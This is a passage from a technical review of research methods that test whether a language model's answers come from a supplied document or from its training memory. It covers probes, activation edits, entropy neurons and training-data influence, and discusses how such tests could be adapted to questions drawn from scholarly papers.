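Other probes test whether the model took its answer from the context or from memory, which the closed-book comparison left open. In an early study, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) used planted contradictions to get reliable labels. They gave a model a false statement, such as that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan, and then had it complete the same sentence. They counted "Japan" as an answer from the context and "the USA" as one from memory, and discarded all other answers.

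The probe was trained on seven groups of relations, such as geography or employment, and tested on an eighth that shared no subjects or answers with them. The best accuracy was 87 per cent, for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. As a control, the probe was applied to the first word of the prompt. It did no better than chance there, since a model processes text from left to right and has not yet reached the contradiction at that point.

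In these prompts the two sources always disagree, so the probe may detect how a model handles a contradiction. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this by leaving the model only one source at a time. They first checked which names in Wikipedia passages a model could supply without the passage. If the model knew a name, they deleted it from the passage, so the model had to remember it. If the model didn't know the name, they left it in and deleted a different name. Then they had the model complete a sentence with the name.

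Their probes reached an F1 (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of up to 0.96 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording provided some signal, but far too little to explain the probes' result. On the earlier study's contradictions, the new probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 without retraining, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier method.

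In the training data, however, the answer appears in the passage whenever the label is "context" and never when it is "memory", so the probe could be detecting that the answer repeats text from the passage. Brink and colleagues tested this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated paragraph. The score of their linear probe dropped to 0.72, and that of a more complex probe fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The linear probe therefore detects more than repetition, but repetition clearly affects it.

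This weakness matters most when the model knows the answer and the text also states it. The probe classified 87.1 per cent of such answers as coming from the context. That may be correct, but nobody has independent labels for these cases, and the answer always appears in the passage, the same cue that caused the probe's earlier errors.

One could also ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the reply, using 155 simple facts and four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads or writes and uses them later. The researchers edited these stored results after the model had answered but before they asked about the answer's source.

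Deleting or replacing the document's part of the store never changed the reply. Replacing the stored results for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document, changed the reply every time to match the other run. The reply therefore depends on something the model stored while answering rather than on rereading the document.

They also found a direction for this stored information by comparing runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, and tested it on types of fact not used to compute it. In the two smaller models, steering along it reversed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the replies, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent. Steering along the same direction while the model was still answering also changed which source supplied the answer, though less reliably.

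The stored information may still indicate only that a supporting document was present, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot distinguish between these possibilities. When the models were asked for the capital of France and given a document that names Paris, they reported the document as their source, although they also answered correctly without it.

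Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tested whether a model's activations show that it saw a supplied passage in training. They compared the activations with and without the passage in nine models. This distinguished seen from unseen passages with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95, where AUC is the chance that a seen passage scores higher than an unseen one. Measures based on how well the model predicts the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. The signal survived when the researchers matched passages by topic, but collapsed on a second benchmark, which they describe as confounded by domain.

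Their labels are also doubtful. They counted Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as seen and passages from after February 2018 as unseen, but all nine models came out in 2024 and had probably trained on many of the later passages. The method may partly detect how old a topic is. Yu and colleagues point out that even with perfect labels, a model that saw a passage in training may not have used that memory for a particular answer.

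### Neurons that may hold back copying

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from context or memory. Entropy neurons are a small group in the last layer that change how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, with little effect on the tokens' ranking. Earlier work had suggested that they limit how much a model copies from its context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation*, using the same kind of planted contradiction. They fixed the neurons at their average activation to remove their influence, then counted how many answers switched between context and memory. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of neurons.

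In Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they fixed 12 neurons.

| Change in Phi-1.5's answers | Entropy neurons fixed (%) | Random neurons fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From memory to context | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| From neither source to context | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| From context to memory | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Compared with the random sets of neurons, the total number of changes was in the top 1 per cent for Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but less extreme for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. The effect was small, with only about 4 in 1,000 answers from memory switching to the context, compared with 2 in 1,000 for random neurons. Most of the effect came from answers that had matched neither source, so the neurons explain only a small part of why a model prefers its memory.

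The prompts also repeat the false sentence almost word for word, which makes copying easy. A question about a paper rarely repeats the paper's own sentence. *INTRYGUE* (2026) similarly criticizes the earlier work for using artificial or short repetitions and not testing realistic contexts.

### Which training documents shape an answer

Another kind of evidence links a model's answers to the training documents that influenced them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions, the method behind the tracing test on 40 arXiv papers. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

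For the factual questions, the researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the maths problems, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Documents elsewhere in the sample contained the result of at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

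The influential documents for maths mostly showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others. This correlation was mostly absent between factual questions, and between control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. The researchers attribute most of the correlation to the procedure and some to the formatting of the steps.

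They conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents rather than by retrieving a fact. For the velmurin derivation, this would mean that pharmacology texts on repeated doses matter more than any text that states the 160 mg. They also find that arXiv, maths sites and code are among the main influences on reasoning. Papers in the training data may therefore improve a benchmark score by teaching methods, even if the model remembers none of their findings.

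The missing answers do not rule out recall. The larger model's top documents also lacked the answer for 70 per cent of the factual questions, which can only be answered from memory. This is partly because the models got half of the factual questions wrong. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that influential documents can also support a fact without stating it, for instance by making a name or a type of relation more familiar. The correlation between problems of the same type is better evidence for procedures, because it does not depend on finding an answer in a document.

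Ruis and colleagues also sampled 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rare documents that contain the worked solutions. They consider this unlikely for such easy arithmetic. It is more plausible for research problems, where only a few documents may contain the method.

Training experiments can test the role of procedures more directly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract sequences that were generated by algorithms and contained no facts about the world, and found that this improved their later training on language, code and mathematics. These sequences are very different from a web page that explains slopes, but the result suggests that a model can learn some useful skills separately from facts.

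### Applying this to questions from papers

The studies described here used exams, trivia, maths problems, Wikipedia and simple statements about people and places, and none trained a probe on questions drawn from scholarly papers. Brink and colleagues' procedure looks the easiest to adapt to them. A tester could take papers whose findings a model can state from memory and delete those findings, then take papers published after its training cutoff and leave the findings in.

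The findings the model remembered would mostly be famous and the ones it did not remember would mostly be recent, so a probe might learn to recognise fame or age. Including older papers that the model does not know would help, and a text-only classifier would show how much of the problem remained. Findings are also often numbers, which Brink and colleagues excluded. A number such as 12 can appear in a paper for several unrelated reasons, and this could lower a probe's score, as planting answers in unrelated paragraphs did in their study.

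Each model would need its own probe, and fitting a probe requires access to the model's activations. Developers of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could run the test themselves, but outside researchers would have to use models with open weights.
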